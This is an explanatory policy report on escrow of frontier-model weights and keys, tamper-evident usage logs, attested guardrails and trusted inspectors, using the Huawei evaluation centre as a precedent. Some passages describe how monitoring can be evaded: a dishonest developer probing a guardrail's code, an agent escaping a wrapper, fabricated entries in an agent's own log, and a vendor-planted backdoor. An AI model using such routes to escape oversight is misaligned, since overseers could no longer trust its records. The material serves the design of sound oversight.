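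### Depositing the weights or only the key

A customer that runs an encrypted model already has the weights on its disks and lacks only the key, so the vendor could place the key in escrow instead of the weights. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, while the weights can fill a terabyte or more.

| | Deposit of weights | Deposit of keys |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains by robbing the custodian | The model, unless the deposit is encrypted | Nothing usable without the encrypted files |
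| What the customer needs at release | Suitable hardware | Suitable hardware and intact encrypted files |
| How the agent can test it | Rebuild and run the model | Decrypt the files and compare hashes |
| A likely mistake | The deposit is incomplete or out of date | The vendor changed the key and did not deposit the new one |

The agreement must also specify where a released key goes. A customer that receives the key directly can decrypt the weights, copy them and train them further. The custodian can instead load the key into the service on the customer's site that unlocks the model only for approved software. The model can then restart with its monitor still in place, and the weights stay hidden from the customer's staff.

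That second arrangement is much easier for a vendor to accept. But once the vendor is gone, someone else must have authority to approve security patches. Otherwise, the customer will have to choose between leaving the system unpatched and being locked out of the model.

### Dividing a key among custodians

A single custodian can lose the key, refuse to release it or give it to the wrong person. Secret sharing reduces these risks by splitting the key so that, for example, any two of three custodians can reconstruct it.

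For a simplified example, take the number 7 as the key and draw a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step:

share = 7 + 3 × custodian's number

The custodians receive 10, 13 and 16. Together, the first two can see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they can go back one step from 10 and find 7. The first alone knows only one point, and lines with any starting value can pass through it. Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no information about the key.

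Suppose that each custodian is available on 95 per cent of days and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its share to a thief. If these events are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is available on a given day | Chance that thieves obtain it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 95% | 1% |
| Three custodians, each with the whole key | 99.99% | 3% |
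| Any two of three shares | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three shares | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

A key that any two of three custodians can release is harder to steal and more often available than one held by a single custodian. Requiring all three makes it harder still to steal, but often unavailable. This comparison depends on the custodians being independent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on identity escrow in China, points out that the state would in practice appoint all the custodians, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". It also lists managing and recovering shares across several institutions as a drawback.

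For a frontier model, the vendor, the customer and an outside custodian could each hold one share. Neither the vendor nor the customer could then open the deposit alone, but the customer and the custodian could still open it together if the vendor went bankrupt. A vendor would be unwise to accept a second government agency as the custodian, because one minister might be able to order both agencies to combine their shares.

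### Existing offers and proposals

No frontier vendor has publicly agreed to place its weights or keys in escrow for a government customer. Secret contracts may contain such a clause, but neither OpenAI's published terms nor the court's account of Anthropic's arrangement includes one.

Escrow companies sell a service for AI. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* lists weights, prompts, training data and deployment settings among the things it can store. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* recommends adding a release condition for when a vendor chooses to withdraw or replace a model, which ordinary software agreements may not cover. However, the company's summary of the service, *AI escrow*, says that users can redeploy the released material "on the same model or a different one". So the deposit may contain a product built on someone else's model but not the model itself, since an application company can't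 deposit weights it has never had.

Customers have a better claim to weights trained on their own data. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, an anonymous guide for businesses, suggests quarterly deposits of such weights. But if the vendor made them by fine-tuning a closed frontier model, depositing the full set would also deposit most of the original model's weights.

The closest public precedent from a large technology company concerns cloud software. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland. If a court forced it to suspend its European services, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep them running. The plan also deals with the shortage of expertise, because the partners already operate data centres. But Microsoft said it would store the copies itself and did not name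 an independent custodian. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a review of the promises by two Microsoft executives a year later, describes a continuity partnership with the German company Delos Cloud but does not mention the Swiss repository.

Some policy researchers have proposed third-party control of keys for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from spreading. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body must grant a key before anyone can deploy the model elsewhere. A customer that wanted escrow for continuity would gain little from this, since the oversight body could refuse the key in the emergency the customer was planning for.

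### What US defence rules say about weights

American defence buyers may ask for escrow but generally can't insist on it. According to *Conduct Acquisition Planning*, an official guide, they should consider escrow and a clause that transfers the software and the rights to it if the contractor goes out of business.

For commercial software, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026), part of the defence purchasing regulations, bars the government from requiring a vendor to give up rights beyond those in its usual licence unless both agree. Under a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government gets only the rights in the licence and must negotiate for any others. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026) directs the department's buyers to use new wording for this part of the regulations from 1 February 2026, so a negotiator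 also has to check the current text.

It is not obvious that weights count as software. The new wording defines a computer program as a set of instructions and excludes databases from software. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* explains that databases can instead count as technical data, like engineering drawings. National Law Review concludes that the existing categories fit weights poorly and sometimes not at all. The choice of category affects what the government may do with a copy:

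| If the weights count as | What the government may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Whatever the licence allows | Further rights need the vendor's agreement |
| Non-commercial software that the vendor paid to develop | Run it on one computer at a time, keep back-ups and modify it | Contractors may use it only for listed purposes, such as urgent repairs |
| Non-commercial technical data that the vendor paid to develop | Use, copy and modify it inside the government | Release outside the government usually needs the vendor's permission |

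Public models such as the ordinary versions of Claude would probably fall in the first row. Claude Gov is harder to place because the definition of commercial software covers a version with "only minor modification", and Anthropic hasn't published enough about Claude Gov's training to show whether it qualifies.

A right to use the weights is also of little help to a government without a copy of them, so the contract has to require delivery or escrow. The department has already had a similar problem with aircraft. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes government auditors who found in 2006 that the Air Force could not set up its own maintenance for the C-17 transport plane as planned because it had not acquired the necessary technical data. The auditors advised securing rights to such data early, while the government still had bargaining power. In guidance issued in August 2025, the department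 told programmes that expect to retrain a model to plan how they will obtain rights to its weights and training data. Trope expects many AI companies to decline to bid on those terms, because the model is their most closely guarded secret.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. The licence would last for the contract term and the vendor would keep ownership of the base model, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The clause might stop a vendor from withdrawing permission halfway through a contract, but it would not give the government a copy of the system if the vendor failed.

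### Theft and the loss of safeguards

Each copy of the weights placed in escrow gives thieves another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in few places and warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. An escrow agent that normally holds accounting software would be poorly equipped to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights.

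The defenders' best reply is that the custodian never has to run the escrow copy, and so can keep it encrypted on disconnected disks with the key stored elsewhere. That is much harder to do with a model in daily use. Depositing only the keys creates no new copy of the weights, so the extra risk is modest if the customer already runs an encrypted model. A vendor whose model has never left its data centres makes a much bigger concession by depositing a copy outside them.

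Release is harder for the vendor to defend, because the customer could train the safeguards out of the model and the vendor couldn't take the weights back. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, raises both concerns about published weights. A release to one government is narrower than publication, but that government could still remove the safeguards in private. Depositing the safety stack along with the weights lets the customer use it but doesn't require it to.

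Releasing the key only to protected hardware avoids most of this, as long as the hardware's owner can't defeat its protections. A government can also argue that it already accepts legal limits on other dangerous equipment after the supplier has gone. The licence can keep the vendor's restrictions in force, but a bankrupt vendor will not check whether the government follows them.

### Disputed releases

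A company's insolvency is usually clear, but a court can take months to decide whether the company has committed a serious breach or supported the model badly enough to trigger a release from escrow. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, a release condition as loose as "failure to support the mission" would have added an argument over whether to release the weights.

Defenders of escrow can answer part of this by narrowing the conditions, for example to 30 days without a working service, and by requiring an arbitrator to decide by a fixed date. Insolvency has its own legal rules. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a template for New York, covers section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a customer keep its rights to licensed intellectual property if the bankrupt company abandons the contract. Weights would probably qualify as a trade secret and so be protected,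 but a customer would not want to test that for the first time during a war.

Export controls are a harder problem for escrow. If a foreign ministry had held an escrow agreement for Fable 5 in June 2026, a custodian in the United States could not lawfully have ignored the order that made Anthropic cut off foreigners. A custodian abroad would be harder for American courts to reach, but the vendor might need the US government's permission to send the deposit there.

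A powerful state may also take the deposit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make its promises about AI more credible by placing assets in escrow, and warns that an aggressive government with powerful AI might steal them back. If the custodian noticed the attempt, it might destroy the assets. This would protect the vendor's secrets, but a customer relying on escrow to keep a service running would lose its fallback.

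### Old deposits, hardware and expertise

EscrowTech lists updates among the most common problems with escrow, and frontier models go out of date faster than most software. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Trope, Secretary Hegseth called for the latest models to reach the department within 30 days of public release. A yearly deposit would usually be several versions behind.

The vendor can avoid this by making a new deposit each time the customer accepts a version. The fallback is then the same model that staff were using the day before the vendor left. It will still fall behind newer models, but it only has to last until the customer has moved to another supplier. The Department of War allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which gives some idea of how long such a move takes.

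Running the released model also takes servers and engineers. A government that has its own may manage, particularly if the engineers took part in the rebuild test. A ministry that rents a cloud service would have to find a large GPU server during a crisis. Foreign customers may also have trouble getting the hardware. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export controls cover even some semiconductor equipment made abroad. The practical solution is to reserve the machines and rehearse a release every year, which costs far more than the escrow fee.

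Some critics would spend the money on alternatives to escrow. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need open-weight models, which they can keep and modify without a vendor's permission. This removes disputes over when to release the weights, but it rules out the closed models that many governments want. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, prefers contracts with several foreign suppliers plus a weaker domestic model. That would cover a bankruptcy or an outage at one vendor without an escrow deposit, and the domestic model would still be available if an export order stopped all the foreign suppliers.

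## Audit logs and evidence that usage rules were followed

A government with a working copy of a model, whether the vendor delivered it or an escrow agent released it, could use it for purposes the vendor has forbidden. On an isolated network, the vendor's best evidence of how staff used the model would be a log to which the serving software adds an entry for every request.

### What a log could record

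Each field in a log could help the vendor check a rule, but nearly all of them would also reveal something about the customer.

| Field | What it could help to check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether only approved people had access | Who works on a secret project |
| Time | Whether use continued after the contract ended | When an operation began |
| Model version | Whether the approved model was running | Very little |
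| Prompt and answer | What the user asked for and received | The secret material itself |
| Tool calls (instructions the model sends to other programs) | Whether the model searched a database or issued a command | Which databases and systems the customer has |
| Classifier score | Whether a filter found the request suspicious | How often staff work on sensitive subjects |

A log would still be unsafe to export with the prompts and answers removed. If requests from one command triple overnight, anyone who sees the times and user names can guess that something is happening there. A foreign ministry would also have to consider that the vendor's home government might demand the records. Even inside the customer's own network, a file of everything its analysts have asked would be valuable to a spy.

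On commercial services, the vendor or cloud operator already handles the requests. Ansari reports in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google for 90 days under its standard terms. But Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

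### Monitoring and verification

Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence about what an AI system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that this evidence is trustworthy. A log is a form of monitoring, so if a ministry sent its vendor a log of harmless requests, the vendor would still need a way to verify it.

Vendors offer more audit logging than evidence that usage rules were followed. Ansari examined the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. All four counted the tokens in each request and could trace requests to a customer's account. Anthropic and Google also signed parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems could detect changes when a customer sent it back, but an outsider could not use those signatures as independent proof of what happened. None of the four offered attested inference through its ordinary service.

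Ansari rates 17 of the survey's 20 methods as inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and three as partly effective: hardware attestation, signed tool calls and limits on the rate of requests. Rate limits are included only on the assumption that a heavy user would still need the vendor's platform, but a ministry with its own machines would not. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning is sound, because most of the methods depend on the cooperation of the platform's operator, which here is the party under suspicion.

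### From chained hashes to a tree

An administrator can delete a line from an ordinary log without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this but makes it detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, which works like the running digest of a machine's start-up files. Each entry gets a value, or link:

link = hash (previous link, new entry)

Editing the 40th entry therefore changes every link from there on. Whoever edited it could recalculate those links too, so the method reveals the edit only if someone else has kept a copy of a later link.

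Hash chains are also slow to check. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that for a log of 80 million events, proving a single event was in the chain might take 800 megabytes of data. The paper's own system, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

The table shows a tree for a log with eight entries, A to H. Each group of letters stands for one hash. AB, for instance, is the hash of A's hash and B's hash together.

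| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top hash | ABCDEFGH |
| Groups of four | ABCD, **EFGH** |
| Pairs | **AB**, CD, EF, GH |
| Single entries | A, B, C, **D**, E, F, G, H |

Suppose an inspector has the top hash and wants proof that entry C is in the log. Whoever keeps the log supplies the entry and the three hashes in bold. The inspector then does the following:

1. Hash entry C.
2. Combine the result with D to get CD.
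3. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD with EFGH and compare the result with the top hash.

If the two match, entry C is in the log exactly as shown, and the inspector has not seen any of the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 16 entries needs four hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

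Tamper-evident logging would take very little computing power at a government site. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and a ministry that sends 50,000 prompts a day averages less than one per second. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old events under agreed rules while proving that nobody removed anything else. This would help a customer whose secrecy rules require it to destroy records after a fixed period.

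### How a published summary exposes rewriting

The top hash summarizes the whole log, and the customer can give it to the vendor without revealing any prompt. Suppose the log has four entries at the end of the first week, and the customer sends the vendor the top hash, ABCD. A week later the log has eight entries, and the customer sends the new top hash along with EFGH, the hash of the four new entries. The vendor combines EFGH with the ABCD it kept. If the result equals the new top hash, the customer has added entries without changing the old ones.

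This exchange is small enough to print on a sheet of paper and carry across an air gap. The vendor does learn the number of entries, because the shape of the tree depends on it.

The World Wide Web already relies on this method. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites and notes that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. The project's guide, *Verifiable data structures*, stresses that outsiders must keep the old top hashes. Otherwise, someone could alter a record and recalculate the entire tree undetected.

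Outsiders must also all see the same log. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log keeper can show different versions to different people. A ministry could, for example, keep one log for the vendor and another for its own inspector. As a remedy, Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the hashes they have received, or that the log keeper publish them. Surety's *Our Technology* describes the company's practice of printing a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*.

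A customer can still change any entries made since it last sent a hash, so one that sends a hash weekly has up to a week to rewrite them. Someone also has to read the log eventually, because even years of hashes can show a vendor only that the old entries haven't changed, not what they contain.

Ordinary cloud logs do not solve this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS's CloudTrail service protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust AWS, which does not work if the operator is a party to the dispute. The operator of a government site is usually the customer, so the hashes have to be kept outside the customer's control.

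### What an intact log leaves unproved

A log can pass all of these checks and still omit a forbidden request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows two permitted requests. Staff may have made only those two, or they may also have made a forbidden one and kept it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell which happened by examining the log alone.

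In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that the software running an AI agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

A system can also leave requests out of its logs without anyone intending to hide them, as happened at the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages, but it must record and justify each search. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, Justice Department lawyers discovered in August 2024 that agents were using an "advanced filter function" to pick out people who had been in contact with foreign targets. The FBI did not consider this searching,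 so it did not count or audit it. The department later said it lacked the historical data to determine whether these searches had been lawful.

Just Security's article comes from critics of the programme who want a warrant requirement, but a court record supports its central point. According to a declassified document quoted in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), use of the filter "resulted in queries of raw information" and the FBI deactivated it. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the surveillance court has since ordered agencies to re-engineer such tools.

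The FBI's log was incomplete because of how the FBI defined a search, not because anyone had tampered with it. Logs of an AI model's use could be incomplete for the same reason. If an analyst gives an agent one instruction and the agent then searches a database 500 times, the contract has to specify whether that counts as one use or 501.

Zhao proposes detecting missing log entries by comparing the log with a second record that the audited party does not write. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The comparison reveals the gap but not its cause, because a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. In a ministry, a separate team could run a network gateway to provide the second record. This might catch a careless unit or a rogue administrator, but it would reassure the vendor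 much less about the ministry itself, because both teams answer to the same minister.

The entries also have to be true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user can insert garbage, which the log will preserve unchanged. A user name identifies the account, but not the person using it. Attestation helps with some fields, because approved software can record the prompt that the model really received, but it cannot show whether the prompt describes the task honestly.

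A second copy of the model may have no log. Encrypted delivery is the best protection against this, provided that the approved software also writes the log. But if the customer's specialists extract the weights from the hardware, the official log will not show it.

It is therefore easier to prove a breach from a log than to prove compliance. In Zhao's scheme, a single confirmed violation contradicts the claim that every action followed a policy. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action and that each action complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, it is "undecidable", and Zhao recommends that the auditor name the missing record instead of assuming guilt or innocence.

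### Which rules a log can test

The parties have to make a rule specific before anyone can check it against a log. Zhao requires them to specify the exact version of the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. A ministry's promise that "humans remain in control", for example, specifies none of these.

Even a well-drafted rule may depend on facts that no log contains, as the following examples show.

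| Rule | What software can test | What depends on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Only named agencies may use the model | Whether each account is on the approved list | Whether people share accounts or pass on the answers |
| Only the accepted version may run | Whether the recorded hash matches | Whether another copy is running elsewhere |
| A person must approve certain actions | Whether an approval for that exact action came first | Whether the person understood the action and was free to refuse |
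| No mass surveillance of Americans | Whether a request involves large amounts of personal data | Whose data it is, and why the agency has it |
| Use must serve a foreign intelligence purpose | Whether the user entered a reason | Whether the reason is true |
| All use must be lawful | Almost nothing | The law, the facts and sometimes a court's judgement |

How much an approval record shows about human control depends on its details. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's chat window shows that a user clicked to confirm an email. The company's policy required an approval naming the recipient and the attachment, made on a separate server. No such approval existed, so the email broke the policy. Similarly, in a military system, an approval that covered a whole session would show little about human control over a particular strike. No approval record can show what the approver understood.

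The FBI again offers a precedent for rules about purpose. Each search has to be for foreign intelligence, reasonably tailored, and based on specific facts that make a useful result likely. Software cannot determine whether a search meets these standards, so since 2019 FBI staff have had to write down their justification for searching for an American, and Justice Department lawyers review it. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found far fewer improper searches in the department's oversight reports after this and other reforms. Most of the rest were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But this finding covers only searches the FBI had identified, and the filter tool shows that there were others. If users of an AI system had to write a similar justification beside each sensitive prompt, a reviewer could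 compare it with the case file.

Several officials also told the Inspector General they worried that the reforms had led staff to stop running searches they ought to run, and that staff might miss a threat as a result. Analysts who have to justify every question they ask an AI model might hold back too, so it would make sense to require reasons only for the kinds of use the vendor has restricted.

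*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on recording automated policy decisions, concludes that logging can support oversight but does not satisfy the obligation by itself. The same applies to logs used as evidence that usage rules were followed, because someone with access to the surrounding facts has to interpret the log entries.

### False alarms

A classifier can pick out log entries for people to read, but most of its alarms may be false when breaches are rare. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, on a public collection of chats. It flagged 54 per cent of the unsafe chats and 11 per cent of the safe ones. Of all the chats it flagged, 59 per cent were unsafe.

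By these figures, more than a fifth of the chats in that test were unsafe. A ministry's staff presumably break the rules much less often. If they sent 50,000 prompts a day and one in 1,000 broke the rules, the classifier, with the same error rates, would catch 27 of the 50 breaches and flag about 5,500 harmless prompts. Only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

A classifier built for a particular contract should do better, and the parties can set it to flag less, though it will then miss more. A filter designed for the public would probably do worse, because defence staff routinely write about weapons and attacks.

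False alarms cause particular trouble on a classified network. If the vendor received only the risk scores, a ministry that had followed the rules might appear to have broken them repeatedly, and it could clear itself only by showing someone the secret prompts. The ministry may therefore prefer to have its own staff review the alarms first, but the vendor then has to trust their verdicts.

### Four ways to let evidence out

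Customers can release some evidence without handing over the log. The options differ in how much they reveal and whom the vendor must trust.

| What leaves the network | What the vendor learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and risk scores | How much use there was, and how much looked suspicious | Definitions can change, and unlogged uses are missing |
| A cleared reviewer's findings on a sample | Whether the sampled uses followed the rules | Rare breaches may escape the sample |
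| A signed compliance statement | What an official is prepared to vouch for | The official may be wrong or dishonest |
| Attested proof that a guardrail ran | That the agreed filter processed a request | The filter can err, and staff may have bypassed it |

Intelligence agencies already release counts. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025* from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence, continues a series that began in 2014. A yearly total does not reveal when any single operation took place, so it is much easier to release than a weekly one.

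A total may explain little on its own, as with the FBI's counts of searches for Americans' communications. The counts fell from up to 3.4 million in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023, but Just Security attributes part of the decline to the FBI counting the people it searched for instead of the searches. The Record reports that the total rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in the latest year, and that the FBI's letter to Congress gave no reason. A vendor that relies on counts should therefore fix the definitions in the contract and expect sudden changes to go unexplained.

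Reviewers with security clearances can examine the records behind the numbers. The law requires the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identifies as a search for an American. At 7,413 a year, that is about 20 a day. No team could read 50,000 prompts a day as carefully, so reviewers would have to sample them. If one request in 1,000 is a breach, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If there are only ten breaches among a year's 18 million requests, a sample of the same size has about a one in 600 chance.

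A Merkle tree makes sampling harder to manipulate. The reviewer can wait until the vendor has received the top hash before choosing which entries to inspect. By then, the customer cannot replace an entry without causing a mismatch with that hash.

Reviewers' independence is limited by what their employer allows. The Inspector General credits oversight with bringing the FBI's past problems to light, but the FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that the office would lose its separate status and its senior leadership post. Vendor employees with security clearances would be more independent of the government customer, but they would have to keep the customer's secrets, as OpenAI's cleared employees must. A joint inspection body could also review the logs.

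Signed statements are the easiest for a classified customer to accept. For instance, an official might certify that no one used the model for domestic surveillance between January and June. The signature shows who took responsibility but adds no evidence about what happened. The statement is worth more if it meets Zhao's four requirements and includes the top hash of the log it relies on, because a later investigator can then check it against the same records.

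Anand Kashyap, the chief executive of Fortanix, which sells technology for hardware-signed records, argues in a commentary for Federal News Network that such records are much better evidence than documents and periodic audits. He is right when the question is which software was running, because a machine can prove that better than an official can. But the official's word may be the only evidence of why a search was run.

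### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system to stop developers of AI agents from advertising guardrails they don't use. A guardrail is a program that checks a model's requests, answers or tool calls and can block them.

In one design, the developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper, a program with public source code that all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, which computes a hash of the wrapper, and only then loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a combined hash of the request and the answer. A user can calculate the first hash from the public code and the second from the request and answer, then compare both with the signed statement.

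The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's servers. In addition to the slowdown of about a third, each signed statement took about a tenth of a second to produce and five thousandths of a second to check. The test also needed a larger rented server, mainly because the guardrail's whole software environment had to fit in memory. That server cost $0.192 an hour instead of about a cent, or 18.5 times as much, but the increase would be small compared with the cost of servers for a frontier model.

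The researchers describe other ways a valid proof could mislead, besides the guardrail's own errors. A dishonest developer can study the guardrail's public code and look for requests that get past it. The wrapper may have a flaw that lets the agent run its own commands inside the protected environment and avoid the guardrail. The researchers also trust Amazon to measure the software correctly and protect the signing keys. A vendor would instead be trusting hardware in the customer's own building, which is a harder case.

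In the original design, the user checks the proof and already has the request and the answer. With an air-gapped customer, the vendor checks the proof from outside the network and has neither. It can confirm that the agreed wrapper signed a statement about some exchange, but it cannot match that statement to a particular prompt. This suits the customer, because the hashes do not disclose the text. A cleared reviewer inside the network could match the statement to the prompt later.

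The vendor could also compare the number of statements with the number of log entries, but this would not detect a request that bypassed both the wrapper and the log.

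## Inspectors and equipment that both sides can trust

Logs, test results and attestation reports are more convincing when someone other than the party under suspicion has examined them. The best-documented attempt to set up such an inspector was for telephone networks. From 2010, a centre in Britain examined equipment from Huawei, a Chinese supplier that the British government considered higher-risk. A supervisory board later published yearly reports on the results.

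### Who ran the Huawei centre

BT, Britain's largest telecoms operator, began buying from Huawei in the mid-2000s. At first BT handled the security risks itself, with help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Other operators then signed contracts with Huawei, and in November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to search the company's products for vulnerabilities.

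Huawei owned HCSEC and employed its staff. Huawei also paid all the centre's costs, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT’s Chinese Kit* (2013). The staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, so GCHQ could veto anyone it distrusted. In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee nevertheless called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and urged GCHQ to employ the staff itself. The UK Government promised a review in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013).

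Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, published that review in December as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and kept the staff at Huawei. Huawei's products contained code from hundreds of other suppliers under non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders would have had trouble seeing it. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers.

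Darroch tried to secure the centre's independence through supervision instead. GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would check the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Government departments and telecoms operators also had seats. The NCSC approved the list of products to examine, and security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered.

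The auditors did find lapses. In 2019, Huawei received three reports before the NCSC and the operators did, though all three concerned minor flaws. HCSEC then changed its software so that nobody could produce Huawei's copy before the others. Huawei also delivered eight of 57 requested items late. A bigger problem arose in 2020, when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of which products HCSEC examined. The board said that no contract should do this, but did not publish the details.

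### What the inspectors found

Huawei paid for HCSEC, but the centre's findings were harsh. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* gave only "limited assurance" that Huawei's equipment posed no unmanaged risk to national security. The *Annual Report 2019* was more critical. HCSEC had examined 39 products in a year and told operators of several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The software of one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Programmers had also given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, which made the code look safer to reviewers than it was. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

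All members of the board, including Huawei's, agreed to these reports. An inspector paid by the vendor can evidently produce findings the vendor dislikes, at least if a government agency vets the staff, approves the programme and receives the results directly.

Getting Huawei to improve was harder. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. In 2019, HCSEC found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband, and the NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch added a command that switched off other defences, and Huawei did not finish the rewrite that year. The board wrote in its *Annual Report 2021* that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability HCSEC found in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

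HCSEC normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it made an exception for a flaw of national significance, withholding the details from Huawei until the British side had dealt with the danger. A government that found a backdoor in an AI model would also have to decide whether to tell the vendor immediately. The vendor is best placed to repair the model, but if it planted the backdoor, an early warning would help it hide the evidence.

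### Matching the source code to the running software

HCSEC's analysts read source code, but the equipment runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. To show that they had examined the right code, the analysts had to compile it themselves and compare the result with the binary in the network, allowing for differences they could explain.

They first tried in 2011 and failed, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. The missing parts were mostly for features that British operators had not bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply all the code, and had done so by the end of 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one.

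The complete code still did not produce matching binaries. Huawei built its software on machines that still held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could give a different result each time. HCSEC had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings. By mid-2018 one product matched, but operators could not install that version because it did not work with other software in their networks. The board's *Annual Report 2020* reported eight successful builds, nine years after the first attempt, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep achieving this without special effort.

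Part of this job would be much easier for an inspector of AI models, because weights don't need compiling. But the software that serves the model does have source code, and inspecting it could involve all of HCSEC's difficulties. HCSEC's experience also suggests limiting the number of versions. Four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Similarly, if a vendor supplied differently trained models to several ministries, an inspector would have to test every model.

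The board pointed out that even a perfect match between the source code and the binary would have given no assurance that the product was secure or well made.

### American sanctions and the power to act

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and a year later it tightened the rules. The NCSC concluded that the new rules could stop Huawei from sending equipment and designs to the inspectors at HCSEC, because HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. While that lasted, Britain's strategy for managing the risk from Huawei's equipment was not viable. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list. But Huawei now had to redesign products without American technology, and the NCSC warned that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the redesigned products.

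The arrangement therefore depended on a government that had never joined it. A European ministry that relied on an American vendor's inspectors would face a similar risk, because an export order could stop the inspectors from sharing what they knew about the model.

HCSEC could report flaws but could not ban a product. Ministers had that power, and in July 2020 they decided that operators had to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision became legally binding in October 2022, when the government served notices on 35 operators, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The order, the UK Government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, cites the Oversight Board's criticisms among its reasons.

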